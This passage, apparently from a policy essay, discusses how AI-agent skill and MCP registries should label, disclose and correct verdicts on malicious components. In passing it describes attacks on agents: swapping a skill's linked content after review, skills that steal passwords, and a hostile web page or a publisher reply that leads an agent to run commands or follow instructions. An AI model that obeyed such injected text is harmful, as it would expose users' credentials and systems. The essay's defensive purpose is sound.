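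An agent component's behavior can also change after a review even if its files do not. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a security firm got a harmless-looking skill through every check, then replaced the content at a link in it. The skill's fingerprint would stay the same, so a daily rescan would miss the switch unless the scanner also opened the link. A "Pass" for such a skill covers only part of what the agent will read.

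Verdicts and listings also spread through copies. The Model Context Protocol project expects marketplaces to fetch new data from the MCP Registry about once an hour. A catalogue that copies one of those marketplaces hourly could show a deleted server for up to two hours, and one that updates less often could show it for much longer. A developer who worked on two large software registries raised this problem in 2025 in *Data replication model, and fast takedown of nasty servers*, and asked for a deletion log that copiers could follow. Some delays last months. ThreatRoundup reported in November that the catalogue skills.sh still listed a malicious skill from AIR Security's investigation, along with three security audits it had passed.

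### The argument for public naming

The argument for publicly naming an unsafe component has four premises: users cannot inspect what they install, removing a component from the registry does not delete the copies they already have, knowing the name lets them act, and mistakes can be corrected. If all four are true, someone with good evidence should publish the name.

Anyone can read a skill, which is usually a page or two of prose, but reading it does not reveal what a linked script does, or will do next month, and few people seem to look. In June Xiong and Zhang found signs of privileged powers, such as running commands, in 85% of the skills they could read, while 78% of ClawHub's listings had neither a star nor a comment. Specialists find skills hard to assess too. Etteib and colleagues' two reviewers could not agree on about a third of the flagged skills they examined. This difficulty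 also counts against naming, because a specialist who accuses a publisher may be wrong for the same reason. The premise that users cannot inspect skills therefore supports public warnings only if the people who issue them meet a demanding standard of evidence.

Removing a component from a registry leaves installed copies in place, but the registry could warn the people who have them without a public accusation. OpenClaw's verification command lets an agent compare an installed version with the registry's current verdict. Where such a check works, it is quicker than a blog post and prevents some of the harm that otherwise only public naming would prevent. It does not help people whose agents never run the check or who copied the skill from GitHub. If a registry returns "malicious" to everyone who checks a skill, it has also named that skill publicly.

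Names are useful only while they stay accurate and people take them seriously. The ClawHavoc attackers changed theirs within days. Few users will follow warnings that cover nearly half a catalogue, yet Yang and colleagues found in the ClawHub audit reports they collected that SkillSpector recommended against installing 45.8% of the skills. These are strong objections to publishing long lists of flags, but weak objections to a short list of confirmed password stealers. Even an old name can help, because copies of a skill may survive after the attacker's account is gone, as AIR Security found.

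The premise about correction is the weakest. MeetingTV says that blocks on its domain continued after Koi corrected its report. A defender of naming can reply that silence also does irreversible harm, because people rarely recover stolen cryptocurrency. That reply works when the theft is well established. When the evidence is weaker, correction is possible only if whoever issued the warning can reach those who copied it, and registries have no reliable way to do that. The argument therefore supports naming confirmed malicious components that people have installed, but not publishing a scanner's raw flags.

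### Nine candidate rules

*Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of research on skills, proposes a "market governance layer" to handle takedowns, repairs and disclosure of what a skill can do. The following rules could be part of that layer. Some exist already, researchers have proposed others, and the rest are inferences from cases such as MeetingTV and Material Theme.

| Rule | Existing practice | Proposal or inference |
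| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate labels for separate findings | ClawHub separates audit status from risk level | Yang and colleagues separate intent from harm; putting the type of finding in the label is an inference |
| Evidence and exact version displayed | ClawHub shows findings, but withholds some evidence from the public | Xiong and Zhang propose showing the version, evidence, date and type of review |
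| Human confirmation before "malicious" | People make the final judgement at Docker; a language model gives the verdict at ClawHub | Inference from scanners' error rates |
| Notice to the publisher, except during active harm | ClawHub emails publishers about malicious verdicts | Notice before publication is an inference from MeetingTV |
| Publisher's reply beside the finding | CVE records can show both sides of a dispute | Inference from CVE practice |
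| Deadlines for appeals | The CVE Program has set them; ClawHub and the MCP Registry publish none | Inference from CVE practice |
| Corrections sent to everyone who received the label | ClawHub restores listings after a false positive | A log of deletions is a proposal; a log of corrections is an inference |
| Commercial interests disclosed | The ClawHub and MCP Registry rules do not require it | Inference from security firms' reports |
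| Legal protection for good-faith reports | HackerOne offers a standard promise for AI research | Longpre and colleagues propose it for AI companies; extending it to registries is an inference |

### What a warning should contain

Automated detectors often confuse one kind of finding with another. Yang and colleagues classify a skill by whether its author meant to compromise the user and whether the skill could cause harm. They call a skill "risky" if it has a legitimate purpose but could cause harm, and "suspicious" if its purpose is unclear. They examined 2,790 findings behind detectors' false positives and traced 36% to access to credentials or to settings and files on the user's computer. One detector had blocked clawcall, a skill that makes phone calls, because the skill sent its login key to the service that had issued the key. Yang and colleagues judged this an ordinary login.

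ClawHub's statuses indicate how worried a user should be, but not why. In ClawHub's *Moltbook Validator* (2026), an automated review labelled a skill "suspicious" although it largely did what it claimed. The documentation described a spam filter that the code lacked, and it did not mention another program that the skill needed. "Incomplete documentation" would have been a fairer label. For the stealth browser skill pkiv/browse, ClawHub could cite its rule against "automation built to avoid detection".

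Separate labels add complexity for the many users who only want to know whether to install something. A registry could put one short instruction at the top, such as "Do not install", and give the type of finding in a second field that software can read. Publishers would still argue about the type, but that is a narrower question than whether they are "suspicious".

ClawHub provides the least evidence about a skill after removing it, when that evidence matters most. According to OpenClaw's *HTTP API*, the public can retrieve moderation details only for flagged skills that are still visible. Once ClawHub hides a skill, its owner can still read the details through the API, but the people who installed it cannot. Even for visible skills, ClawHub withholds the raw text that triggered a finding.

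A warning also has to identify the version it covers. ClawHub bases a skill's moderation status on the latest version. A program that queries an older version has to check a separate field to see whether the status applies to it, and a careless developer could easily skip that check. The warning should also name the language model used for the scan. When Yang and colleagues changed the model in one detector, its false-positive rate rose from about 7% to 31%.

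Xiong and Zhang also propose that registries show whether a status comes from a metadata check, an automated scan or human inspection, and that they mark files nobody could read as unresolved instead of clean. Both proposals are easy to implement. Displaying the evidence is riskier because working attack commands can help imitators, so a registry should publish only as much as users need to recognise and remove the component.

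Registries should also preserve the evidence themselves. During Xiong and Zhang's study, the public GitHub archive of ClawHub's skills became inaccessible and ClawHub stopped providing the text of users' comments. Of 61,990 listings, the researchers could match only 276 exactly to the files they had saved in March. ClawHub's rapid growth partly explains the low number of matches, but an innocent publisher could have the same difficulty proving what an old version contained.

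### Human confirmation before "malicious"

A rule could practically require a person to confirm every "malicious" label, but not every warning. In May ClawScan labelled 206 skills malicious and 25,504 suspicious. If two people spent an hour each on every malicious verdict, the work would take 412 hours, or about ten weeks for one full-time employee. Reviewing the suspicious verdicts the same way would take that employee more than 25 years.

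This step is needed even for a scanner that produced no false positives in testing. In Yang and colleagues' tests, ClawHub's fixed rules blocked none of 591 benign skills, but that result is consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.5%. The rules also caught only 7.4% of the malicious skills. At those rates, if 0.3% of a registry's skills are malicious, as few as 4% of the scanner's flags might be correct.

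Human reviewers make mistakes too. Yang and colleagues rechecked the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed as malicious, and agreed that only 95 were. They judged 34 benign and the other 28 risky or suspicious. The two teams may have applied different definitions, and the later team was not necessarily right. Still, if a registry had published all 157 names after the first review, dozens of publishers could have cited the second in their defence. A registry should therefore call a component malicious only when its reviewers find specific evidence of intent, such as code that hides a transfer of passwords.

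The main drawback of human confirmation is delay, which could be disastrous if the component stayed available in the meantime. A registry can block downloads within seconds, label the component "held for review" and decide later whether to use a stronger label. ClawHub already refuses some skills without accusing anyone. It currently rejects any skill that contains compiled Python files, because AI-Infra-Guard cannot inspect them.

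### Notice, replies and appeals

A registry or security firm should normally contact the publisher before it names a component, because the publisher may know something that the analyst doesn't. The exception is active harm, such as a skill that is stealing passwords, because advance notice gives the thief time to destroy evidence and leaves more people exposed. OpenClaw likewise does not guarantee a warning before it acts on obvious abuse. The exception needs limits, since every analyst who believes a component is malicious will think it urgent. A reasonable test is whether people would lose data or money during the wait. If the registry has already blocked the component and nobody is known to be losing anything, giving a few days' notice does little harm.

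Displaying the publisher's reply next to the finding lets users judge a disagreement for themselves. It suits a case like clawsy, whose publisher gave a specific technical explanation for the flag. But an attacker could write a reassuring reply, and an agent that reads the page might treat the reply as an instruction. A reply should therefore not lift a block, and the registry should keep replies short, mark them as unverified, forbid links and commands in them, and leave them out of the data that agents read.

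Appeals need deadlines because a long appeal can ruin an honest publisher who eventually wins. A registry could set limits of a few business days, like those in the CVE Program's first dispute policy, for appeals about components it has blocked or called malicious. Automated rescans could handle milder complaints. The registry should also assign each appeal to someone who did not make the original decision.

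Attackers could exploit the appeal deadlines by filing hundreds of appeals at once. If the registry lifted a block whenever it missed a deadline, their malware would return to the catalogue, but if missing a deadline had no consequence, the registry could ignore it. A compromise is to keep the block but replace "malicious" with "disputed, decision overdue" until someone decides the appeal. Honest publishers would still lose downloads during the delay, but their components wouldn't stay labelled "malicious" without a review.

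The same care should apply to holds on a publisher. In the Material Theme and stylus cases, an operator acted against everything a publisher had made because of one suspected component. If ClawHub hides a publisher's other skills as a precaution, it should state on each skill's page that the account is under review. Otherwise people may assume that ClawHub found malware in each of them.

### Corrections, commercial interests and legal protection

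The issuer of a warning can send corrections only to people it knows about. Registries could partly solve this by publishing a free feed of changed verdicts and requiring blocking tools and other catalogues to follow it if they reuse the data. ClawHub could add this condition, since it already asks third-party directories to link to its listings and not to republish blocked content. PolicyLayer already has a feed of changes, but includes it in its paid licence. The feed should be free so that an honest publisher's recovery from a warning doesn't depend on every catalogue buying a subscription.

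A feed would not reach people who copied a list by hand, so each warning could carry a date after which they should check it again. Letting warnings expire would be riskier, because a password stealer does not become safe after 90 days.

Every finding could, with little effort, name the person or firm that made it and state whether they sell protection against the danger or compete with the publisher. Readers may then discount a true finding because a vendor made it, which is one more reason to display the evidence. The registry's own interests also matter. OpenClaw does not apply its install-time trust check to official ClawHub publishers, whom ClawHub has most reason to protect, or to the skills bundled with the program. This may save time, but an attacker who took over an official account could avoid the check.

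Legal protection for people who report components is the hardest rule to put into practice, because a registry cannot stop a publisher from suing. It can promise not to punish people for honest reports that turn out to be wrong. OpenClaw warns that abuse of the reporting system can lead to action against an account, and it could add that an honest mistake is not abuse. A registry could also make publishers agree not to sue over good-faith reports, but this would take a remedy away from people like Michael Robertson, the founder of MeetingTV, and courts might refuse to enforce the agreement. A better arrangement would protect private reports to the registry and leave people responsible for what they publish themselves.

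### Three test cases

The following cases are hypothetical. In the first, a calendar skill with 300 installations sends saved passwords to a stranger's server. In the second, a popular MCP server is not malicious, but a hostile web page can make it run commands on the user's computer, and there is no fix yet. In the third, a non-malicious to-do list skill requests full control of the user's email when it only needs to read messages.

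| Case | Silent removal | Registry label | Full public naming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Password stealer | Stops new installations, but the 300 existing users do not learn that they need new passwords | Reaches users who return to the page or whose agents check | Reaches the most victims and tells the attacker almost nothing new |
| Unpatched flaw | Leaves existing users exposed and may cut them off from the eventual fix | Lets users take precautions, but also shows attackers where to look | With technical details, gives attackers a method before users have a fix |
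| Excessive permissions | Takes away a useful tool without telling anyone why | Tells users what the skill can reach and the publisher what to change | Adds little protection and may ruin an honest publisher |

The registry should block the password stealer at once, without contacting its publisher. Two reviewers could confirm the finding the same day if the script is readable. The registry should then publish the skill's name, owner, versions and fingerprint, along with the address that received the passwords and advice to change them. It should also message the people who installed the skill, if it can identify them. It should name the account but not accuse its owner of a crime, since someone may have stolen the login. The registry should not wait for certainty, because decoded code that sends passwords to a stranger easily meets any sensible threshold for naming, and each day of delay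 gives the thief more time to use the passwords.

For the flawed server, the researcher should first report the problem privately and set a deadline. The MCP Registry's present policy would keep the server listed, which is right in this case because users will need to find the repaired version. If the maintainer releases a fix, the researcher can publish an advisory with the affected versions. If the deadline passes without a fix, the advisory should leave out the exploit code and recommend removing the server or running it in a sandbox. Evidence that attackers are already using the flaw would justify publishing the same advisory immediately.

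The registry would mainly help by attaching the advisory to the listing and passing it on to the catalogues that copy its data. The label should read "vulnerable" and give the version numbers. Calling the server "malicious" would be false. A blocking tool that treated the two labels alike might delete the server from computers where a sandbox already made it safe.

The to-do list skill needs only a label, such as "This skill can read, send and delete your email. Its described features only require reading." The registry should send the label to the publisher before displaying it, since the reviewer may have overlooked a feature. If the publisher narrows the permission, the next version should appear without the label, and the old version should keep it. If the publisher refuses, the registry can leave the skill available, because users who have read the label can decide for themselves. But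 if an agent installs skills without asking anyone, its developer should make it get the user's approval before it accepts control of an email account, whatever the label says.
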